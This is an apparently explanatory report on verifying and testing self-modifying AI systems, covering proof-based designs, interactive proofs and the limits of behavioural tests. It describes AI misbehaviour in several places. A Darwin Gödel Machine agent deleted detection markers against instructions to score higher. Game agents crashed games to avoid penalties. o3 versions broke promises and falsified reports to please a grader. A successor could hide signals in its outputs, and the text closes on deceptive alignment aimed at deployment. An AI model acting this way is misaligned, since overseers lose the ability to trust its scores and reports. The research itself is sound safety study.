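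The searcher reasons from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the rewards and costs, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the utility function *u*. It can lengthen a proof only through instructions that add an axiom, apply a rule of inference, or record something it has just read in its own memory. An invalid line therefore never gets in, and checking takes almost no effort. The machine compares the latest line with a target theorem of this form:

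$$u(\text{switch at time } t) > u(\text{do not switch at time } t)$$

The machine hands control to *switchprog* at time *t* if the line matches and *t* has not yet passed, and it cannot run *switchprog* any other way.

The machine takes the first rewrite it can prove is an improvement. By Schmidhuber's main theorem, this rewrite is the best option available, given the axioms, the utility function and the initial searcher. If the machine does not switch, it goes on searching, so the value of not switching already includes the value of every rewrite it might find later. Suppose a rewrite is worth 10 and would delete the searcher, while another hour of searching would reduce utility by 1 and turn up a rewrite worth 15. Not switching is then worth 14, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false.

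Schmidhuber assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but if the machine may run forever, the theorem requires them to be sound. For example, a machine given the false but consistent axiom that Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction could prove that it should switch to a program that searches for the contradiction and collects an enormous reward on finding it.

The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Everitt and colleagues found that this rule makes self-modification harmless.

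### Why the machine rarely finds a useful rewrite

Some rewrites have easy proofs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine is partway through a long set-up phase that earns nothing, when it could earn rewards by pressing a lever. A short proof shows that it should stop and press the lever. In another, the machine proves that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the brief time the change takes, without calculating the exact utility of either option.

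Harder proofs may take far too long to find. The initial searcher runs all possible proof-writing programs side by side and gives each a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. Schmidhuber proves that this takes at most a constant factor longer than the best proof-writing program, but the factor can be huge. If the best program has 30 instructions, each chosen from 10 possibilities, the factor is about 10<sup>30</sup>. At a trillion steps per second, the searcher would need about 32 billion years for each step of that program. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it must first use the slow searcher to find the proof for that rewrite.

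Proofs about the physical world also depend on assumptions that nobody can prove. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that any real machine's memory may become corrupted, so the machine's conclusions depend on assumed probabilities. It infers that proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. That seems right, but it seems a weaker objection to proofs about code, for which Fallenstein and Soares consider logic a natural tool.

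One objection to the Gödel machine is that it meets the Löbian obstacle. Schmidhuber says that a proof justifying one rewrite automatically covers all the later rewrites it leads to. The target theorem requires this, but the machine still has to prove that theorem. If the new version will also rewrite itself based on proofs in the same theory, the old version has to show that those proofs can be trusted.

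The machine also has trouble evaluating the option of staying the same. If its theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might later accept any program at all, including, by luck, the best possible one. The machine cannot rule this out because it cannot prove that its theory is consistent. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it cannot prove any rewrite strictly better than staying as it is.

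A rewrite that only makes the program faster seems to escape both problems. Suppose the new version runs exactly the same program at twice the speed. It does whatever the old version would have done, but sooner. If acting sooner is never worse, the new version is at least as good, whether or not the theory is consistent. That is enough for a relaxed target theorem that Schmidhuber also allows, with ≥ in place of >. A Gödel machine could therefore justify becoming faster much more easily than it could justify changing what it decides. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system that borrows the name, tests its rewrites instead of requiring proofs.

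### The suggester-verifier design

Fallenstein and Soares's own design takes a default action unless an untrusted component proves that another action has at least as high an expected utility. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, write this program in three lines. They call the untrusted component the suggester and the proof checker the verifier.

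For the registers, a suggester that offers 2 and 6 can attach a short calculation showing that this pays 20 dollars. If it offers 3 and 5, no valid proof exists in a consistent theory, and the machine does nothing.

The suggester's proof is easier to find than the Gödel machine's, because the suggestion only has to match a simple default, not everything the machine might find later. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) sets out what the builder would have to prove if the suggestion were to build a successor of the same design and give it control of the registers.

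| What the builder must prove | How this looks for the registers |
|---|---|
| The successor always takes its default or an action that its own theory proves at least as good. | The builder can read this in the successor's code. |
| The successor's default is at least as good as the builder's. | Both defaults leave the registers at 0. |
| The action really installs the successor. | The copying routine has to write the intended code to memory. |
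| Whatever the successor's theory proves is true. | By Löb's theorem, the builder cannot prove this if the successor uses the builder's own theory. |

Only the last requirement depends on the successor having a verifier of its own, and it is the one that fails.

Soares relaxes the requirement about installation, since a cosmic ray or another agent might interfere. The builder may instead weigh the chance of failure, but it can credit the successor only with the value of its default, which is zero here. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a corrupted copy writes a wrong pair and loses 1,000 dollars. The builder calculates an average loss of 10 dollars and refuses, even if a working successor would almost certainly have earned 20 dollars, because it has no proof of that.

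The builder can avoid the last requirement by keeping the only verifier. The successor then replaces only the suggester and has to submit a proof with each proposal. Human designers who trust the theory can allow any suggester. But if the machine treats replacing its suggester as another action that needs a proof, the same problem returns. It would have to prove that its verifier will approve only good actions in future, which again means proving its theory sound. So the designers have to exempt such replacements from the proof requirement.

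Fallenstein and Soares also found a partial way to give each successor its own verifier. They use an endless sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is right about statements of the form "at every time, this checkable condition holds". They can rewrite a comparison of expected utilities in this form if each reward lies between 0 and 1 and later rewards count for less and less. Given two finite horizons, the agent adds up the suggested action's expected rewards to the first horizon, counting every later reward as 1, and the default's expected rewards to the second horizon, counting every later reward as 0. If the first total is at least as large as the second for every pair of horizons, the suggested action is at least as good as the default. Checking each pair takes only a finite calculation if the agent can compute the expected rewards exactly.

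Kumar and Fallenstein tried to turn this research into a working program. They had already implemented the step from "provable" to "true" in the proof assistant HOL4 (Fallenstein and Kumar 2015, *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*). To do this, they had to assume the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that ordinary set theory cannot prove it exists. By assuming an infinite hierarchy of such sets, they could also implement model polymorphism, a partial solution to the Löbian obstacle.

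The working agent was meant to operate in Botworld, a simulated grid whose robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram other robots. It was to rewrite itself into a provably safe agent of the same design, where "safe" could mean that a certain robot survives. By 2017 the researchers had only a partial proof that the design was correct. They estimated that another four person-years of work remained, on top of more than 25 spent on the underlying tools, even though Botworld's rules are known exactly. One difficulty was that the suggester's proof had to contain its own copy of those rules and of the utility function, and the time needed to make this copy grew faster than the number of definitions. AI has since made proofs much easier to write, but the researchers' list of needs also included "Specifications Needed!", and specifications are still needed.

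### Changes that carry proofs

Amin describes a more modest arrangement that already runs. It has a system to be modified, a proposer (a person, a language model or a search program), and a gate that accepts a change only with the right evidence. In her main example, the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and its rule for applying functions is data that a running program can change. Every change must come with a proof that it is a conservative extension, which roughly means that whatever already worked must keep giving the same results. Lean's kernel checks the proof.

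One change makes numbers behave like functions that multiply, so that the expression (2 3 4) gives 24. The expression (+ 1 2) still gives 3, and the gate accepts the change. Another change would double every numerical result, turning that 3 into a 6, so no proof exists and the gate rejects it.

This criterion is attractive because nobody has to state what the interpreter is for. But it protects only behavior that already worked. The expression (2 3 4) previously had no result, so a change that made it evaluate to 9 would presumably also pass. The criterion therefore gives little protection in situations the builder could not handle, which are where the builder worries most about what its successor will do.

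The gate's own criteria can also change if the change passes another gate one level up. Amin lists the theory of this repeated self-reference as an open question, and the Löbian obstacle is one reason to expect difficulties.

Most AI agents that modify themselves use weaker checks than a proof. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), a control loop changes the software around a frozen language model. The model writes tests from a description of a bug, and the loop keeps a test only if the unrepaired program fails it. The paper applies some classical guarantees to this loop, but treats their validity under this kind of self-modification as an open conjecture.

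A compiler is a clearer example of self-improvement. It translates programs from a language that people write into instructions that a processor runs, and it can translate its own source code. If it is changed to produce faster programs, it will also run faster once it has compiled itself. Its specification is also unusually clear, because each translated program must behave as the original does.

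Suppose somebody proves that the first version meets this specification for every program. The second version is the first version's translation of the compiler's source code, so it behaves as that source code does and is also correct. The same argument covers all later versions. The CakeML compiler has already undergone this kind of verified self-translation. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here, because no version relies on proofs that a later one will find. The argument works because behaviour stays the same, as with the Gödel machine that only doubles its speed. A compiler that invents new ways of translating needs a new proof for each of them.

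Ken Thompson showed in 1984 why the proof has to cover the finished machine code. He described a compiler that inserts a backdoor into a particular program and, when it compiles its own source code, adds the code that does this to the new compiler. Its owner can then delete this code from the source, but every later version of the compiler will still contain it, and nobody can find it by reading the source.

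A correct compiler can also leak information, because its specification allows many translations of a program that behave identically. If the compiler serves several users, its choice among these translations could reveal one user's code to another. In the register example, both "2 and 6" and "6 and 2" pass the check, so a successor with other goals could use the order to send one bit to anyone who reads the registers. The builder can require the smaller number first, but the successor might then send its message by varying how long it takes to answer. One remedy is to make the successor commit to a single fixed rule of behaviour from a set the builder has approved, and to prove that the rule does not depend on anything secret.

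### What machine-written proofs cover

For a long time, the standard example of verified software was seL4, an operating system core that keeps the programs running on it separate. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, completed a further set in August 2026 for a common type of processor. These show that the code does what its specification requires, and that one program can neither interfere with another nor obtain its private data without permission. All of these proofs depend on a published list of assumptions.

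*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic, working with the company Theorem, had its model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026). That is 900 times as many lines as the original seL4 proof, though machine-written proofs may well be wordier.

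The property proved is much narrower than seL4's. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the project turned these tests into specifications automatically. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 places where a test enters a library, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one processor type and the Linux operating system.

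The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover them. OpenNET reports that during the work Claude also found hundreds of errors that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

Still, this is far from a proof about goals. An image-opening library that turned every photograph into a black rectangle would satisfy the specification, as would a register program that writes 3 and 5 and then exits normally. The proofs also concern conventional programs and show nothing about what Claude, the neural network that wrote them, is trying to do.

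*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, came closer to proving the properties users want from a program. It used AI agents to verify the reference code of Signal, a protocol for encrypted messages. The agents proved, for example, that past messages stay secret and that a conversation can recover its security after a break-in. Lean's kernel checked all of the roughly 6.5 million lines of proof, but people still have to trust the approximately 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that the proofs rely on. Cryptographers had already worked out what "secure" should mean for these properties, but nobody has done the same for "pursues the builder's goals".

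*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) objected that proofs were extremely hard to write and that every revision of an agent would need new ones. Machines have since largely removed the difficulty of writing proofs. The paper's other warning, that a verified agent may produce undesirable results, still holds. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, likewise find in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Keles is very optimistic about machine-written proofs but notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

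### Interactive proofs

Some claims have no proof short enough for the builder to read, but the builder may still be able to check them by asking questions. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weaker verifier, which then accepts or rejects the claim.

Two graphs, A and B, each have four numbered points and three lines. Graph A is a chain, with lines joining 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4. Graph B is a star, with lines joining 1 to each of the other points. The prover claims that the graphs differ in shape, so that no renumbering of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose a graph, renumbers its points at random, shows the result to the prover and asks which graph it came from. If the verifier chose B and renumbered the star's centre as 3, the prover sees lines from 3 to 1, 2 and 4. The prover answers B, because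 only B has a point with three lines.

If the claim is true, a capable prover always answers correctly. If both graphs had been chains, the renumbered graph could equally well have come from either, and any prover could only guess. The chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is 1 in 1,048,576. These two graphs are easy to compare by eye, but the verifier's work remains simple even for graphs with thousands of points. The verifier has to keep the coin tosses secret, since a prover that saw them could pass every round.

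*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the general definition. Let *S* be the set of cases in which the claim is true. The verifier must accept a case in *S* with probability at least 1 − ε<sub>*c*</sub> when the prover is honest. It must reject a case outside *S* with probability at least 1 − ε<sub>*s*</sub> whatever the prover does. The two error rates must add up to less than 1. In the example, ε<sub>*c*</sub> is 0 and ε<sub>*s*</sub> is about one in a million.

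If the prover may send only one message, a verifier with limited time can check claims that have a reasonably short written proof. With many rounds of questions, it can check any claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if that computer would need an astronomical amount of time. Two provers that cannot talk to each other let it check still more, because it can compare their answers for inconsistencies.

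These results assume a verifier that follows a carefully designed procedure. Hammond and Adam-Day tested whether neural networks could learn such procedures from examples. They first trained small networks to tell whether two graphs of about ten points had the same shape, and made the verifier too weak to do this alone. With one prover and several rounds of questions, the verifier became almost perfect. It did not improve when the prover could send only one message or when two provers debated. Hammond and Adam-Day attributed this mainly to the task, which has a simple solution if the verifier can question a single prover.

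Their other experiment, which is closer to a builder's problem, used Python programming exercises with correct solutions. A language model inserted a subtle bug into some of them, typically by changing about seven characters. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to tell correct programs from faulty ones with the help of the stronger GPT-4o. All the arrangements beat a verifier trained alone, and those with several rounds of questions did best, by around 11 percent.

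The verifier trained alone may have been a weak baseline, though. When Hammond and Adam-Day changed the training procedure, that verifier became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the interactive arrangements hardly changed. They warn against treating the method in its present form as a guarantee of safety. They also point out that the training teaches a powerful model, at least in part, to mislead a weaker one.

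Many questions about an AI system's behaviour also depend on human judgement that cannot be calculated. In a debate, two AI models argue before a human judge, but this assumes that the models are equally able and that one of them is honest. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 paper, shows that a single prover can be enough if the calculation may consult an outside source, such as a person or a database. The proof works when either a small share of wrong answers from the source never changes the result, or the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula whose values at a few points determine all the others.

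The first condition holds for a question such as whether most of a million comments are polite, if the majority is large. It fails for a plan with one disastrous step among a million harmless ones, because a single wrong judgement changes the verdict. The second condition can hold for some mathematical data, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for human opinions.

### Checking everything a stronger successor proposes

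A weak builder might hope to use a strong successor safely by permitting only those actions that the successor can convince it are good, either with a written proof or by answering questions. The gap in ability need not matter, because interactive proofs are designed for a verifier much weaker than the prover, and a checker can verify a written proof that no human understands.

But an interactive proof needs a set *S* that is defined before any questioning begins, and here *S* would have to be the set of good actions. In the programming experiment, test cases showed which programs were faulty. The builder has no comparable way to tell whether an action is good unless it can state its goals exactly and describe enough of the world to work out what the action would lead to. The method works well when the builder can do this, as with the registers.

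If the definition is slightly wrong, a stronger successor is more likely to find harmful actions that pass. The successor also chooses which acceptable action to propose. If a thousand actions pass the check, a successor with other goals can pick the one that best suits those goals each time, so the builder would also have to check the actions' combined effect.

Checking also takes time. A successor that could act a thousand times per second, but has to wait a second for each approval, works at a thousandth of its speed. It also has to write the proofs. In OpenNET's figures for the 123 libraries, proving that a program of 18,000 instructions would not crash took about 600,000 lines. While the check is running, the machine takes its default action, and if that is to do nothing, a car on a motorway would not be safe.

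The builder can save time by approving a whole program at once, with a proof that covers everything the program will ever do. This is practical for a simple controller, but it may be impossible for anyone to write such a proof for a large neural network. If the program acts on proofs it finds itself, the builder also faces the Löbian obstacle again. Separate checks are therefore most useful for decisions that are rare and can wait, such as whether to accept a change to the successor's code.

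## What a simulated test can and cannot establish

It may be impossible to prove everything a large neural network will do, but the builder can run the network in an artificial environment and use the result to decide whether to deploy it. The builder has to choose the environment, the situations the successor will face, what to observe, and a rule for deployment.

Suppose the builder now has many register puzzles, each with its own sum and product but the same payments as before. The successor is a trained network that reads a puzzle and either fills in the registers or leaves them alone. So that the puzzles can stand in for harder tasks, assume the builder can grade practice puzzles but cannot check the successor's answers after deployment. The environment is a simulated computer, and the situations are 3,000 practice puzzles. The builder observes what the registers hold at the end of each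 run and deploys the successor if it never wrote a wrong pair.

Each of these choices can spoil the result. The simulated registers might hold larger numbers than the real ones. If every practice puzzle has a solution, the builder never learns what the successor does with an unsolvable one, such as finding two whole numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 13. A builder that looks only at the registers misses whatever the successor does elsewhere on the machine. If the rule lets a failed successor retrain on the same 3,000 puzzles and try again, the successor may memorise the answers.

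For many tasks, the hard part of testing is observing what the system does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that an AI system may take many complicated actions in a field its overseers don't understand, and that they may be unable to tell whether it is being honest. A successor might also behave well just to get deployed, but testing has serious limits even if it has no such plan.

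### How much 3,000 passes show

A successor that fails with probability *p* passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 0.1 percent, the chance of 3,000 passes in a row is about 5 percent, and for any higher failure rate it is smaller. Statisticians therefore give 0.1 percent as the upper 95 percent bound on the failure rate. After *n* tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons, who might otherwise call a technique safe because none of their patients has come to harm. It takes the rule from a 1983 paper called *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

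A failure rate of 0.1 percent means about 1,000 failures in a million decisions. For the puzzles, that would be profitable, because the failures would cost a million dollars in total and the successes would earn almost 20 million. If a single failure could ruin the builder, 3,000 tests would be far too few. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of any failure in a million decisions is below 1 percent, the builder would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

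The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, and using it as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators apply the rule to side effects that did not occur in trials, and warns that this can make the side effects look more common than they are. Suppose a successor has been tested on only 100 puzzles and passed them all. The bound is about 3 percent, and at that failure rate the builder would lose about 10 dollars per puzzle, so it rejects the successor. But if the builder starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, the expected rate after 100 passes is 1 in 102, and the successor should earn 10 dollars per puzzle. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that different priors (starting assumptions)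 meant to be neutral can also lead to conflicting decisions. They recommend basing the prior on everything one knows.

These figures assume that the tests are independent and that the builder picked the practice puzzles at random from those the successor will face. Running a deterministic program 3,000 times on the same puzzle counts as only one test. The bound also applies only to a single successor chosen before testing. If the builder tries 20 successors that each fail 0.1 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of them passes all 3,000 tests is about 64 percent.

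A builder can learn more from a test by measuring how likely each query is to cause a failure, as well as counting failures. A language model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get dangerous instructions. A typical evaluation uses hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model may process billions each day. To study this gap, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured each query's probability of getting a dangerous answer. The highest probability in a set of queries grew in a regular way with the size of the set, so they could extrapolate to larger sets from the ten riskiest queries in a small one.

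Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 100,000,000 chance of a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the number of zeros in the odds keeps halving each time the set grows tenfold, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. Yet running each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have produced no dangerous answers.

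Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of set sizes, about a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so it can forecast rare failures only in the kinds of situations the test included.

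### When a pass is no evidence

A failure rate measures behaviour, but the builder also wants to know whether the successor has the intended goals. Passing a test is evidence that the successor has those goals only to the extent that one with different goals would have been less likely to pass.

Suppose the builder gives a 10 percent prior probability to the successor being bad. A good successor always passes, and a bad one reveals itself in each test with probability *q*. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the successor is bad after *n* passes is

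$$P(\text{bad} \mid n \text{ passes}) = \frac{0.1\,(1-q)^n}{0.1\,(1-q)^n + 0.9}$$

For 500 passes, the result depends almost entirely on *q*.

| How often a bad successor reveals itself | Its chance of passing 500 tests | Probability of a bad successor after 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 test in 100 | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 1 test in 1,000 | 61% | 6.3% |
| 1 test in 10,000 | 95% | 9.6% |
| Never | 100% | 10% |

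In the last row, a million passes would make no difference either. The builder usually doesn't know which row applies. If it thinks a bad successor is equally likely to belong to the first row or the last, 500 passes reduce the probability of a bad successor from 10 percent to about 5.3 percent, because they rule out almost all bad successors in the first row and none in the last. More tests of the same sort would then waste money, and the builder would do better to look for a situation in which a bad successor from the last row behaves differently from a good one.

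### Different goals with the same behaviour

It can be hard to find a situation in which a system that has learned the wrong rule behaves differently from one that has learned the right rule. Suppose a network is trained to find two numbers from their sum and product, and the answers to the practice puzzles happen to be 2 and 6, 2 and 7, and 2 and 8. The network might learn to write 2 and then the sum minus 2, which is right for every practice puzzle. Given a sum of 8 and a product of 15, it would write 2 and 6, although the answer is 3 and 5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two real cases. A game-playing system that earned rewards for collecting a coin learned to run to the right, and a program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

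More varied puzzles would expose the rule about 2, but not a successor that aims to make the marking program record a success. As long as the marking program is correct, that successor gives the same answers as one that aims to solve the puzzles.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states that a test can verify a hypothesis about a system's goals only if no other hypothesis gives the same probabilities for everything the tester might observe. Otherwise, the test only narrows the hypotheses to those that agree on the tested cases and may differ elsewhere. Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour had already found that many goals usually fit the same actions. Santos-Grueiro adds the case in which the system's behaviour depends on signs of the test itself. This dependence can be simple fragility, for example if a network has learned to rely on the tidy format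 of its practice puzzles. A test still provides useful evidence when it finds a failure or shows that certain failures do not occur under the tested conditions.

Many of the remaining differences are harmless. A successor that values every outcome 10 dollars more than the builder does still makes the same choices. By Gumbau Mezquita's argument about coverage, some program passes any given finite set of tests and fails on every other input, but training is unlikely to produce such an odd program by accident. The realistic danger is a simple substitute goal, such as "run to the right", which a builder has no strong reason to consider less likely than the intended goal.

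### Where the simulation differs from the world

Some situations are missing from a test because the builder cannot create them. Carlsmith gives the example of how an AI system would behave if somebody had genuinely cured cancer, or if the system became much more intelligent. Some tasks also take months, so the builder can try only a few of them.

In *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, Marks (2024) writes that simulations can vary in their level of detail, how much of the thing simulated they include, and how long they run. He proposes judging potentially dangerous systems by extrapolating from simple, partial simulations, because he thinks the Löbian obstacle may rule out a proof. The extrapolation is the weak point, because a successor whose plans take a year to do any damage looks harmless in every run that stops after a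 day.

A successor also changes the world it acts in. A program that trades shares can practise on recorded prices, but its orders don't affect those prices as they would in a real market. Its effect on real prices grows with the amount of money it controls.

When a successor gains enough power, it faces choices it never had in the test. If Anyone Builds It's *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to a book about superintelligence, describes testing a future dictator by first making him mock dictator of a town. The townspeople can still beat him up if he abuses the position, and he has no army to intimidate a parliament. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* uses the example of King Lear, who divides his kingdom according to how his daughters treat him while he still rules it. Lear's elder daughters flatter him deliberately, but a sincere person may also abuse power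 they have never had before.

The builder can't safely offer the successor a real chance to seize control to see whether it declines. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". It gets worse as successors become more capable, because they have dangerous options in more situations, which leaves fewer situations the builder can safely test. For example, a system skilled enough at manipulation could be dangerous in any long conversation.

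An agent may find options its builder never imagined. Salib describes game-playing systems whose designers penalised them for getting killed. The systems learned to crash the game when they were about to lose, using complicated sequences of actions that human players would have struggled to find. The designers discovered this because the flaw was in the software they were testing with. If an option of this kind exists only in the real world, the builder will first learn about it after deployment.

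Cold Takes contrasts AI with cars, where test crashes give a fairly good idea of what will happen in a real crash, and an undetected fault usually leads to a recall. Tests of AI are still useful despite these gaps. Carlsmith notes that he can be confident his best friend wouldn't kill him, although the friend has never had a good opportunity to do so, and that engineers got the moon landing right on the first critical attempt. A successor also needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will meet. And researchers can study an AI system far more thoroughly than they can study a person, by running it on huge numbers of inputs and changing one detail at a time.

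But both his examples depend on knowledge beyond the tests. We understand friends partly because their minds resemble ours, and the engineers had a well-tested theory of how spacecraft move. If Anyone Builds It accepts that engineers with that kind of understanding sometimes succeed on a first attempt, but argues that nobody has it for AI. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly large-scale behavioural study could produce a comparable theory.

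### From a weaker system to a stronger one

A builder may have years of experience with systems weaker than its successor. Cold Takes compares relying on this experience to studying human medicine only on laboratory mice. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions in many fields but would misdirect a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury.

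A builder could give a weaker system a fake opportunity to take over and train it to refuse. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that this shows only how a system behaves when it is weak enough to be fooled. A stronger successor would understand a real opportunity in detail, perhaps because it had created the opportunity itself. Its internal workings may also differ from those of the system the builder studied, so applying the test's results to the successor requires an untested theory of how minds change as they become more capable.

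Some evidence suggests that lessons carry over. Anthropic had automated researchers look for training methods that reduce particular alignment failures. Across ten such failures, the best methods also worked outside the conditions used to develop them, including on models up to 4.7 times larger. This supports building successors in small steps and testing each one before making the next. Carlsmith likewise regards a first success in dangerous situations as meaningful evidence for the approach behind it, although each later step into new dangerous situations is again a first attempt.

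The argument in *If Anyone Builds It* depends on one step, from a system that has no real chance of taking over to one that does. That step may not be small, and we cannot learn much about it from larger models that still have no real chance of taking over.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had their program test its own rewrites because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. For example, another tool might help a programming agent or might only confuse it.

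The system begins with one programming agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it selects an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The selected agent studies the logs of its test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The language model stays frozen, so only the code around it changes.

The new agent first attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts about 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a larger set. An agent can stay in the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. This was useful because the best agent's lineage included two drops in performance.

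After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Versions without the archive, or without agents that improved their own ability to make changes, did worse. The gains extended beyond the chosen tasks. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot, which that run had never used, and it still did much better than the original agent when the researchers changed its language model.

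The Polyglot results also show why a builder should test a chosen successor again on new tasks. The best agent scored 38 percent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. A builder should expect a drop like this after picking the highest of many noisy scores.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in its language model. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as plain text, without running anything. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool.

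One agent reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 by deleting the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the detector had no markers to find. A builder that chose by score alone would have deployed this agent instead of the one that had made real progress. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see it.

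Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks leave out a property such as safety, repeated self-modification could worsen misalignment with each generation. They suggest keeping one part of the system unmodifiable so that it can evaluate the rest. In their system, the agents could not change the procedure that selects and archives them.

Later work has extended the design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a measure of each clade (an agent and its descendants). According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. As a system becomes able to edit more of itself, it becomes more important to prevent it from changing how it is scored.

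### Learning to please the grader

Deleting the markers was a single trick, but training can also teach a network a general habit of doing whatever gets a high score. Reinforcement learning works like a long series of tests, in which a grader, usually an automated process, scores the network and training adjusts it to raise its scores. Suppose training could produce 1,000 different networks, of which 10 do what the builder intended, 10 do whatever they expect the grader to reward, and 980 fail the test. The test eliminates the 980, but half of the 20 networks that pass are the kind that do whatever they expect the grader to reward.

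Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. While the grader rewards the intended behaviour, such a model acts exactly like one that has the intended goal. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed.

Two copies of the same model were trained on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

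The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The gap also widened over training in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports. When the grader disagreed with users or OpenAI's leadership about harmless matters of programming style, later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones did. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

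An ordinary honesty test could easily have missed this. If the late version believed the grader rewarded honesty, it would keep its promise in 91 percent of runs, and a builder might conclude it was mostly honest. Training against the remaining failures might not help, since it could just teach the model more about what the grader rewards.

The results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, so other training methods might have a weaker effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before the method worked reliably. If a new model showed no sign of reward-seeking, the builder could not tell whether the model was indifferent to the grader or the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

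## How a more capable successor could pass the test with other goals

A reward-seeking successor passes tests because it pursues the score. A successor could also be deceptively aligned, meaning that it pursues a goal unrelated to any test and wants a good score only because it leads to deployment. Suppose the network that solves register puzzles has come, by an accident of training, to value finding large prime numbers. The builder will delete it if it searches for primes during the test, but it may find many if it solves 3,000 puzzles correctly and starts searching after deployment.

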